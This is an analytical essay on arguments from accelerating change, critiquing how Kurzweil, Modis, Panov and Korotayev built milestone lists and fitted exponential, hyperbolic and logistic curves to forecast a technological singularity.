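# Arguments from accelerating change: reference classes, small samples and curve fitting in long-run trends

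## What the argument from accelerating change says

The argument from accelerating change, or argument from acceleration, is an inference from the distant past to the near future. Simple cells had the Earth to themselves for billions of years. Humans appeared within the last few million, farming is roughly ten thousand years old, and industrial machinery a few hundred. Writers who use the argument take these shrinking gaps, or the matching rise in the growth of population and output, and infer that another radical change will come soon, usually within this century. In steps, it runs:

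1. Great transitions have come at shorter and shorter intervals, or growth has become faster and faster.
2. One process lies behind the whole series.
3. That process will carry on in the same way.
4. So a radical change is near.

The best-known version comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who endorses every step. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as the continuation of biological evolution. Each stage supplies better tools for the next, so the pace rises. In his account, the first cells took billions of years, each major shift took a century or two by 1000 CE, and each now takes a few years. He thinks these intervals are halving about every decade. He concedes that any single technology reaches its limits, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so technology as a whole keeps improving.

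Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the idea to François Meyer, who in 1947 proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration and supported the human part of it with four dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described the history of the world economy as a sequence of exponential eras. Kurzweil's essay followed in 2001 and his book *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The physicist Theodore Modis published a list of turning points in 2002 but concluded that change would soon slow down. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov fitted his own list in the early 2000s. In 2020 Roodman used modern statistics to model twelve thousand years of world output.

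### Where the criticisms land

If the shrinking gaps come from the way people choose and remember events, the argument fails at step 1. The pattern would then be a selection artefact, meaning that it reflects how cases were chosen, remembered or preserved rather than the process under study. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives several ways this can happen. We have more data on recent times, and recent events look more dramatic. People compiling the data can pick points that suit them without noticing. People who already expect a singularity are also more likely to fit curves that contain one. Population series are less exposed to these problems because they don't require anyone to judge which events were great, although researchers still have to estimate early figures, such as the population in 5000 BCE.

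Step 2 depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to base a forecast on. Roodman defends the use of reference classes. Citing work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, he argues that people forecast better when they check the details of a case against the record of similar cases. But the forecast changes with the class chosen, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. A forecaster who uses the first record expects steady growth to continue, while one who uses the second expects a dramatic change. A forecaster could also accept that growth has accelerated but deny that a single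 process explains it. If farming and industry each began a separate era with its own steady growth rate, the relevant sample is a handful of jumps, however many years the data cover.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes step 3. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) is about runaway growth in machine intelligence, but its main point, that good ideas get harder to find, is general. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. His semiconductor example supports both sides. Between 1971 and 2014 chip research became eighteen times less productive, but chips kept improving on schedule because firms put in more people and money. In Roodman's model, too, output can grow at a rising rate while the returns to research fall, provided that all the inputs together, including technology, bring more than proportional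 returns. The dispute therefore depends on whether the inputs can keep rising, which a trend line can't settle.

Anyone who grants the first three steps still needs a date, and the date comes from a curve.

### Three growth curves

Thorstad points out that "accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 adds more each time, so its absolute growth is rising, but its relative growth is a constant 100% per step. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also accelerates in absolute terms, so this kind of acceleration alone is not a reason to expect the end of an era.

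Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the main cases with one equation, dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is the size of the thing that is growing, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly size feeds back into speed. When r = 1, speed is proportional to size and growth is exponential, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay the same. For example, a quantity might double every ten years.

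| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with size, which is called hyperbolic growth. One such curve, with r = 2 and a starting size of 1, is 100/(100 − t), where t is the number of years since the start.

| Year | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
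| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Years to next doubling | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. The curve becomes infinite at year 100, its singularity date.

Logistic growth starts as an exponential and has a brake. Ord's version subtracts a term, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The extra term is negligible while A is small and cancels growth entirely when A reaches K. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same early doubling time as the exponential above:

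| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 60.2 | 204 | 506 | 804 |

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Ord shows that such growth doesn't always end in a singularity. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, then A grows as a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Kurzweil's model of computing power is also a double exponential. Evidence that growth rates have risen is therefore not by itself evidence for a singularity date.

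On linear axes, an exponential, a hyperbola and the first half of a logistic curve look alike, because each is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. They are easier to tell apart on a semi-log plot, which marks the vertical axis in powers of ten. There the exponential is a straight line, the hyperbola still bends upward, and the logistic runs straight and then levels off. Johansen and Sornette (2001) apply this test to world population in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The curve from year 0 to 1970 bends upward on a semi-log plot, so population grew faster than exponentially.

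A log-log plot has powers of ten on both axes. When it shows change over time, the horizontal axis counts the years left before a chosen end date. A hyperbola is straight on such a plot if the end date is its singularity date, while the exponential and the logistic climb steeply and then flatten. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, draws the same series for world output in all three ways, and a straight line fits well only on the log-log plot. It fits partly because Roodman took his end date, 2047, from his own fitted model. It also helps that the stretch from 10 to 100 years before that date gets as much width as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000, which makes the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the line.

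### Why an early logistic passes for an exponential

The logistic above, a second logistic with a ceiling of 10,000 and the pure exponential reach 15.8, 16.0 and 16 in year 40, and 31.0, 31.9 and 32 in year 50. A measurement error of 5% would hide these differences, even though the first curve eventually levels off at 1,000, the second levels off at 10,000 and the exponential keeps growing.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tabulates the gap between a logistic and the exponential that matches its early growth. When the logistic has covered a share p of the way to its ceiling, the exponential is higher by p/(1 − p), which is 11% at a tenth of the way up, 33% at a quarter and 100% at the halfway point. Modis then argues that a trend with serious effects on society must already have covered about a tenth of its course, which would leave roughly a tenfold rise to come. He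 bases this on a handful of cases, such as American oil production, and on an analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can still eat when they are small. This is an assumption about ceilings that the early part of a curve can't confirm.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). They construct a family of curves that grow purely exponentially up to half their ceiling and then slow down. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would reveal nothing about where the ceiling is. In practice, early fits tend to put the slowdown close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. For example, forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil production kept appearing for decades while production kept rising. The familiar reply that every exponential turns into an S-curve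 is therefore true, but it doesn't help predict when growth will slow.

### Good fits and small samples

A close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the length of task that fifteen successive AI models could complete, and put the turning point in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for an exponential. But the S-curve had three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and it was fitted by minimising that same error, so the two errors were not directly comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released contradicted the forecast.

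A curve with enough adjustable constants overfits its sample, meaning that it matches the random variation as well as the pattern, and then forecasts badly. Sandberg's overview includes an extreme case, an equation by the astronomer Gerald Hawkins for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thought. The equation has three constants and is based on five data points. Each gap between steps is a quarter of the one before, which gives steps in 1926, 2021 and 2045, with later steps converging on 2053.

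A high R² doesn't show which curve is right, either. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports two different hyperbolas for world population from year 1 to 1973, with R² values of 0.9991 and 0.9963. The second would have looked like an excellent fit to anyone who hadn't tried the first.

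The effective sample size of a dataset is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Suppose fifteen authors each list the same twenty great events, which makes 300 dates. If they all copied from the same textbook, the effective sample size is only twenty, and any mistake in the textbook appears fifteen times. Partial copying is nearly as bad. When n estimates of one quantity have errors with a correlation of ρ, the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For fifteen estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9 per event, so the 300 dates carry as much information as about 38 independent ones. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the authors share.

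If events are independent, it takes fairly few of them to detect acceleration. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider an idealised stream of improvements that arrive at random, either at a steady rate or at a rate that rises by a fixed percentage with each arrival. Telling the two apart takes roughly (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) events, where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the rate per event and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of error in either direction. That is about 15 events if each one raises the rate by 10%, and about 70 if each raises it by 1%. Their observer knows the starting rate and the size of the possible rise beforehand and misses no events. No historian has these advantages. Still, the shortness of milestone lists seems to be a smaller problem than the way compilers put them together.

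The best check on a fitted curve is a hold-out test, in which the analyst fits the model only to earlier data and compares its forecast with later data. Roodman fitted his model to world output up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward. The actual figure for 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of those paths, a miss that a fit to the whole series would have hidden. Even this test isn't quite clean, because Roodman already knew the later figures when he chose the type of model, and only data that arrive after publication avoid that problem.

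### What "singularity" means

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. It can mean accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion in which smarter systems build still smarter ones, or the arrival of superintelligence. Others use it for a point past which prediction fails, a shift to a new form of organisation, or a crisis caused by growing complexity. A few use it for the midpoint of a logistic curve, where change starts to slow. The last meaning is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

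Sandberg sorts the main uses into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Historical trends bear mostly on the first. He thinks such data probably can't support or refute the other two, since an intelligence explosion could begin without a long run-up in the historical record. Someone who argues from ever closer milestones to a superintelligent machine has therefore switched from the first meaning to the third.

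Kurzweil's Singularity is change so fast that it ruptures human history. It is not a mathematical singularity either, since he says outright that the growth rates stay finite. However, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes his milestones as lying along a hyperbola, whose equation does become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow such a curve to infinity. He compares the case with physics, where an infinity in a model marks the point at which the model stops applying. On that reading, a historical trend must break no later than the date at which the curve fitted to it becomes infinite.

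## Kurzweil's chart and Modis's list of milestones

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, presented the argument from acceleration as a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". It shows about twenty events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight diagonal line.

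At both ends of the line, the gap between an event and the next one is about half the first event's age. Life is nearly four billion years old, and in Kurzweil's account cells with nuclei followed about two billion years later. The personal computer was about thirty years old when the book came out, and the World Wide Web had followed it after fourteen years. A second version of the chart plots the same data on a linear time axis, where nearly everything since the first primates piles up at the right-hand edge.

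Kurzweil explains the line with his law of accelerating returns. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he says that the order in an evolutionary process grows exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as the speed and cost-effectiveness of computer chips. If the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for changes in the basic technical approach, keeps doubling every decade, the twenty-first century will amount to about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. By the same calculation, the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years.

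His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his old dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival in 2024 that after 2029 diligent people would gain more than a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. The sequel puts information technology at the centre of the law, arguing that it gets exponentially cheaper because each advance helps engineers design the next. Researchers can test this version of the law against data on computing, but the older and wider claim that technology continues an acceleration billions of years old depends on lists of milestones.

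### Where the points came from

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) describes an earlier version of the argument that he saw in Kurzweil's slides at an event in Atlanta. Lanier asks whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could likewise choose milestones in space exploration, from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

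Lanier also objected that even a real trend can stop. Dinosaurs competed by growing larger, and a dinosaur extrapolating from that trend might have expected its descendants to be able to touch the moon. When Lanier was a child, it seemed to him that the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights movement and the movements that followed were leading to a moral singularity in about 1969.

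Kurzweil answered the first objection by using other people's lists. In a talk (Kurzweil 2006), he said that the compilers had not been trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most of them hadn't discussed acceleration. The 2005 book plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The milestones scatter around the same diagonal, and Kurzweil concludes that the line doesn't depend on his selection.

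The lists are less independent than this suggests. For the original chart, Kurzweil's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite fossil papers, an encyclopedia and the Computer History Museum's timeline. These sources can establish when reptiles appeared, but not that reptiles and personal computers belong among the twenty or so greatest events in the history of life, which was Kurzweil's choice. Thirteen of the fifteen lists are the data in Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The fourteenth, by Richard Coren, is in an appendix to the same paper, and the fifteenth is another list by Modis, from 2003. So Kurzweil checked his own selection largely against one other person's compilation.

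### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis began with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists by other people and found twelve. He added a thirteenth of his own, which he says the other twelve influenced "to some extent". He counts 302 dates in all, although the lists printed in his appendix add up to 283.

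The longest of the thirteen lists is Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, with 47 entries. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single year, so that one day stands for about 41 million years and one second for about 475 years. In the dates Modis gives for it, fifteen entries in a row, from the first worms to the first hominids, come at one per calendar day, and the last eleven, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, come at one per second. Neither stretch accelerates, and much of the acceleration in the whole list comes from the switch from days to seconds. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be reporting what happened in each time slot, but kept the list.

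Other lists are slanted in other ways. Three cover only primates and human ancestors, and one of these counts individual fossils as milestones, such as an upper jaw from Samburu in Kenya. Two of the thirteen lists come from the same conference volume. Only Modis and the biochemist Paul Boyer drew up their lists to answer Modis's question: what are the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe?

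The series is weakest in the twentieth century. Modis says he needed his own list partly because the other compilers had neglected that period. The two most recent milestones in his final series, which matter most for a forecast, come from his list alone. One combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy and is dated fifty years before 2000. The other combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome and is dated five years before 2000.

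To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider, on a logarithmic scale, the further back they go. He chose the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates, and he took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, each on average 2.2 times as old as the next.

The regularity of the result comes partly from this procedure. If buckets widen in proportion to their age and each one yields a milestone, the gaps between milestones will also be roughly proportional to age, which produces the diagonal on Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil presents the clustering as a way to remove noise, but it also removes irregularities that might have counted against a smooth trend. Still, the buckets couldn't have produced the acceleration on their own. If the compilers had spread their events evenly over fifteen billion years, most of the recent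 buckets would have been empty. The lists have more events near the present, whether because history sped up or because people remember recent events better.

### Complexity as one divided by the gap

Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world. No accepted measure exists, so he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one:

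Importance = Complexity × Duration

He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, because each is of the highest importance. The complexity added by a milestone is then a constant, set to 1 in his tables, divided by the number of years until the next milestone. The DNA and transistor milestone scores 1/45, because the next one came 45 years later. Agriculture scores 1/8,200 and the origin of life about 1/1,900,000,000. By this measure, the DNA and transistor milestone added about 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life did.

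The result follows from the definition, since nobody measured how complex a cell or a transistor is. Saying that complexity has soared means only that the gaps have shrunk. Modis calls the definition "intuitively obvious", but one could argue the opposite. Printing matters partly because so much followed soon after it, and a long pause after an invention might mean that it didn't lead to much. The definition also makes the complexity of one milestone depend on when the next arrives. If nothing of note had happened after 1995, the Internet's contribution to complexity would have kept falling every year.

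### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted two curves to these values, plotting them against milestone number, from 1 to 27, rather than date. The 28th milestone had no value yet because the next one had not arrived. In the exponential fit, each gap is about 47% as long as the one before. Gaps that shrink by a fixed ratio add up to a finite total, like the doubling times of the hyperbola in the previous section, so Modis's exponential has a singularity date in calendar time. He calculated that all future milestones would arrive within 26 years of 2000.

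The other is a bell-shaped curve showing the speed of logistic growth. It rises like an exponential, peaks at the midpoint of the S-curve and then falls. Its peak came at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. On this curve, the milestones had just been at their most frequent and would now come further and further apart.

Modis compared the fits using chi-square, which squares each data point's distance from the curve, scales it by the expected error and adds up the results. A sound model should score close to its degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. The exponential scored 28.3 with 25 degrees of freedom and the logistic 20.2 with 24. Modis reports these as confidence levels of 30% and 70%. If the exponential were true, chance alone would give a fit at least this poor about 30% of the time, and the equivalent figure for the logistic is about 70%.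 Neither result is a reason to reject a curve. The percentages are easy to misread as the probability that each curve is correct.

The exponential and the logistic fit about equally well except at the most recent point, as Modis (2024) acknowledges in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. This weakens what would normally be a fairly good reason to prefer the logistic, a drop of eight points for one extra constant. With his published constants, the exponential gives a gap of 29 years after the DNA and transistor milestone, while the gap in his data is 45 years. Both dates come from his own list, and where a cluster had only one entry he set the margin of error "arbitrarily", at the average of the others. The preference for decline over runaway acceleration therefore depends on one judgement about which events since 1950 were great ones. Kurzweil's chart lists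 the computer, the personal computer and the Web separately, so it has no 45-year gap there.

Modis also appeals to common sense. If the exponential trend continued, milestones as great as the Internet would be five days apart by 2025, which he finds absurd. He is right that the trend had to fail at some point, but a symmetrical decline is only one of many ways it could have failed.

### The forecasts since 2002

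The two curves led to very different forecasts, and the dates also vary between Modis's papers.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential, counted from 2000 | Exponential, counted from 1995 | Logistic, counted from 2000 | Logistic, counted from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2013 | 2008 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Second | 2020 | 2015 | 2083 | 2078 |
| Third | 2023 | 2018 | 2152 | 2146 |

In 2002 Modis labeled the figures "years from now" and added them to 2000. But in his formula, each figure is the time since the previous milestone, and he had dated the Internet milestone to 1995. His later papers count from that milestone, which is consistent with the formula and moves the forecasts five or six years earlier.

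In his first full check, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2020), Modis wrote that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that none had appeared. In his next paper, he counted five missing milestones by 2021. He wrote that there had been many small ones but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he accepted AI as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast, and expects the next one in 2050–2052.

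The exponential has clearly failed in its literal form. It predicted an unlimited number of milestones by about 2020, or 2025 on the later count, which no selection of events could match. In 2012 Modis had already pointed out that it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. The logistic came closer but also missed. If AI is the next milestone, it came 28 years after the previous one, whereas the logistic predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 13.

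That score depends on Modis's decision about what to count. His 2025 list combines AI, big data and social media into one milestone dated 2023, although hundreds of millions of people were using social media long before then. Had he counted social media separately, at about 2008, the exponential's first forecast would have come true on time. Modis recalls a woman telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he doubted that people a thousand years from now would agree. He may be right, but he was judging his own forecast without a rule for what counts that was fixed in advance.

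The same difficulty affects Kurzweil's claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. The personal computer and the Web came fourteen years apart. Starting from that gap, a doubling every decade implies roughly fifteen to twenty further shifts of similar size by 2026, with the latest less than a year apart. A supporter could probably list that many shifts, most of which a sceptic could reject.

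The newer data are also narrower. Modis now covers only the human period, from the domestication of fire onwards, with 14 milestones drawn from 128 dates. He reused three lists from 2002: Sagan's, Boyer's and his own, which he now credits jointly to himself and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. ChatGPT supplied another 25 milestones, which he checked and edited, and four scientists suggested one or two additions each. Because ChatGPT was trained on existing writing, its choices are poor independent evidence of which events writers consider important. Modis also fitted only the logistic this time, so he did not compare it with continued acceleration.

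The position of the peak is another reason for doubt, because each fit puts it just before the last milestone. It fell at milestone 27.89 of 28 in 2002, at about 13.7 of 14 in 2025, and at 12.83 of 13 when Modis tried his method on Coren's list. The date of the peak moved from about 1990 in the first paper to about 2015 in the later one, about as fast as time passed. Modis takes the new fit as support for the old one, since the Internet still lies close to the peak. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues found that early logistic fits usually err by placing the peak near the present.

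Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, is more cautious and calls the milestone approach a heuristic indicator. The last three gaps between milestones in the paper's table are 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis sees the gaps shrinking more slowly in recent times, and they are no longer halving at each step, but 28 years is still the shortest gap on the list. The forecast for 2050 can test the two views against each other only if someone says beforehand what would count as the next milestone.

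### Can anyone extend the line?

In September 2005 Kevin Drum, a blogger who broadly agreed with Kurzweil about AI, raised a different problem in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. The Countdown chart stops about thirty years before the book appeared. Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The line does imply roughly that, because if the gap between an event and the next one is half the event's age, an event from a month ago should have had a successor two weeks later.

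Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He is right about the axis, since years before the present can shrink towards zero but never pass it. But Drum extended the plot only through three decades that were already over, which the axis does cover. After the Web, the trend line implies further events in about 1997, 2001 and 2003, and Kurzweil's chart includes none. Drum's objection therefore stands, because either the trend had broken or the list was incomplete.

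In 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly took the point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that any log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero, which is always the present. On his argument, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

Kelly's "any" is too strong, because milestones that came steadily, one every hundred years, would lie on a horizontal line and would not pile up at the present. So the slope of Kurzweil's line does carry information about his list. Kelly also describes the straight line as exponential growth, but exponential growth is straight on a semi-log plot, not on this one. He is right about Franklin, though, as the dates of Modis's 28 milestones show. The last two columns give each gap as a share of the milestone's age, first for an observer in 2000 and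 then for one in 1800. If that share is constant, the points lie on a straight diagonal line.

| Milestone | Years to the next | Share of age in 2000 | Share of age in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8,200 | 43% | 43% |
| First cities | 6,093 | 55% | 56% |
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy, city-states | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance | 316 | 59% | 93% |

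On a chart that covers ten powers of ten, both columns would look like the same diagonal. The jump at the end of the 1800 column is matched by one in 2000, when the gap after the DNA and transistor milestone was 90% of that milestone's age. Franklin would have had as much reason as Kurzweil to think that the line was about to end, and he would have been wrong by more than two centuries.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) repeats that Drum's extension is "utterly invalid". He also makes a better argument, agreeing that an exponential looks the same everywhere but saying that its effects change along the curve. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, and the world changed, though the shape on the graph was the same.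 He is right that a smooth curve can cross a threshold that matters.

To predict when that will happen, however, a forecaster needs to know where the threshold is and have a curve that can be extended. Kurzweil says a curve can be extended only if time is on a linear axis and there are reasons to think that growth won't level off first. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart has a logarithmic time axis, so by his own rule it can't be used to predict a date. He says that such charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. For extrapolation he refers readers to a different chart, of how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone, and his date of 2045 comes from his curve for computing power.

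## Panov's list and the near-perfect hyperbola

Kurzweil drew his milestones along a straight line but fitted no equation to them. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov fitted one to his own list in *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005). He treats the history of life and civilisation as a single process, divided into phases by "biospheric revolutions". His English paper lists nineteen, and an earlier Russian version includes a twentieth, the collapse of the communist bloc.

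The table gives the Russian version's dates, with the midpoint where Panov gave a range. The last column shows the gap to the next event as a share of the time left until 2027, the end date from a later fit.

| Revolution | Date | Gap as share of time left |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 63% |
| Oxygen crisis, complex cells | 1.5 billion years ago | 63% |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million years ago | 57% |
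| Reptiles take over on land | 235 million years ago | 72% |
| Mammals replace dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 66% |
| Many new kinds of ape | 22.5 million years ago | 80% |
| First hominids | 4.4 million years ago | 59% |
| First stone tools | 1.8 million years ago | 64% |
| Fire | 650,000 years ago | 38% |
| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 69% |
| Neanderthal culture, burials | 125,000 years ago | 68% |
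| Hunting gear and art of modern humans | 40,000 years ago | 74% |
| Farming | 10,500 years ago | 47% |
| Cities and writing | 3500 BCE | 52% |
| Empires, iron, new philosophies | 650 BCE | 44% |
| Start of the Middle Ages | 515 CE | 65% |
| Printing, early manufacture | 1500 | 64% |
| Steam and electricity | 1835 | 60% |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 53% |
| End of the communist bloc | 1991 | – |

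Under Panov's scaling law, each phase is shorter than the one before by the same factor, here called r:

tₙ = t* − T/rⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of the nth revolution, T is the length of the whole period (about four billion years), and t* is the date on which the revolutions converge. The best fit gave r = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. Infinitely many phases fit in before t*, as with the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola.

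Panov cautioned that there is no exact method for selecting the revolutions, that any date could move by up to 30%, and that the formula can't support serious predictions about the far future. His own interest was in the past, and he extended the law one step back from the origin of life. This gave him five to seven billion years for the chemical evolution that led to the first cells. The Earth is younger than that, and by an estimate he cites, this stage took less than 200 million years here. Panov suggested that the chemistry began on older planets and that its products reached Earth through space. A sceptic could just as well say that the law failed the paper's only test against evidence from outside the list.

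### Korotayev's refits

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow refitted both Panov's list and Modis's. He divided 1 by the gap in years after each event to get a rate in events per year, then fitted a power law to the rates. He took Modis's list from Kurzweil's book, where it has 27 milestones and starts with the Milky Way.

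| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singularity date | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Because the exponents are close to 1, he dropped them. For the first list, this leaves rate = 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. This equation implies that great shifts happened roughly once per billion years two billion years ago, once per millennium in Roman times and once per century around 1829.

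Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted both lists before he ran these fits. He was persuaded because the two compilers had worked independently. Modis was in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and both told him they hadn't known of each other's work. All of Modis's sources were in English. Of Panov's thirty, eighteen were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations and three were in English, and none was on Modis's list. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's paper for this comparison because the English one cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, as Modis does. The events differ too. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Korotayev concluded that a simple law has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

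### What any log-uniform list produces

A list is log-uniform if its events are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so that each event is r times as old as the next. Let x be an event's age, counted back from the end date. The next event then has age x/r, and it follows that:

gap = x − x/r = x(1 − 1/r)

rate = 1/gap = [r/(r − 1)]/x

This is Korotayev's equation. The exponent of 1 follows from the even spacing, whatever the events are. The constant, r/(r − 1), depends only on how densely the compiler sampled the timeline. It is 2 if each event is twice as old as the next, 1.5 if each is three times as old, and 11 if each is only 10% older. Korotayev's 2.054 means Modis's milestones are typically about twice as old as their successors. Panov's factor of 2.67 gives a constant of 1.6, and most of the difference from Korotayev's 1.886 disappears if one keeps the exponent of 1.01.

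A blogger had published essentially the same derivation twelve years earlier, in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), and fitted a straight line to Modis's data on linear axes, with an R² of only 0.7.

Two invented lists show what the result depends on. Ages and gaps are in years, and rates are in events per thousand years.

| Log-uniform: age | Gap | Rate | Evenly spaced: age | Gap | Rate |
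|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8,000 | 0.125 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 500 | – | – | 1,000 | – | – |

In the first list the rate doubles whenever the age halves, so on a log-log plot the points lie on a line with a slope of −1. In the second list the rate is constant, so the line is flat wherever the end date is set. Korotayev's method therefore produces a hyperbola only when the events are log-uniform, or close to it.

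On any list, the gap after an event cannot exceed the event's age, because the next event must also happen before the end date. Rate multiplied by age is therefore never below 1, so no point can fall below the line where it equals 1, which has a slope of −1. The real points lie just above this line. The gaps range from 38% to 80% of the event's age on Panov's list and from 34% to 75% on the Modis–Kurzweil list.

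In both cases the largest share is more than twice the smallest. A factor of two hardly lowers R² when the rates span eight powers of ten, as Modis's do, from one event in six billion years to one in 45 years. If events fell at random along a logarithmic timeline, about as densely as on Panov's list, each gap would be equally likely to be any share of the event's age from 0 to 100%, and R² would still be about 0.97. The two real lists are more regular than that, in Modis's case partly because he merged his dates in buckets that widened with age.

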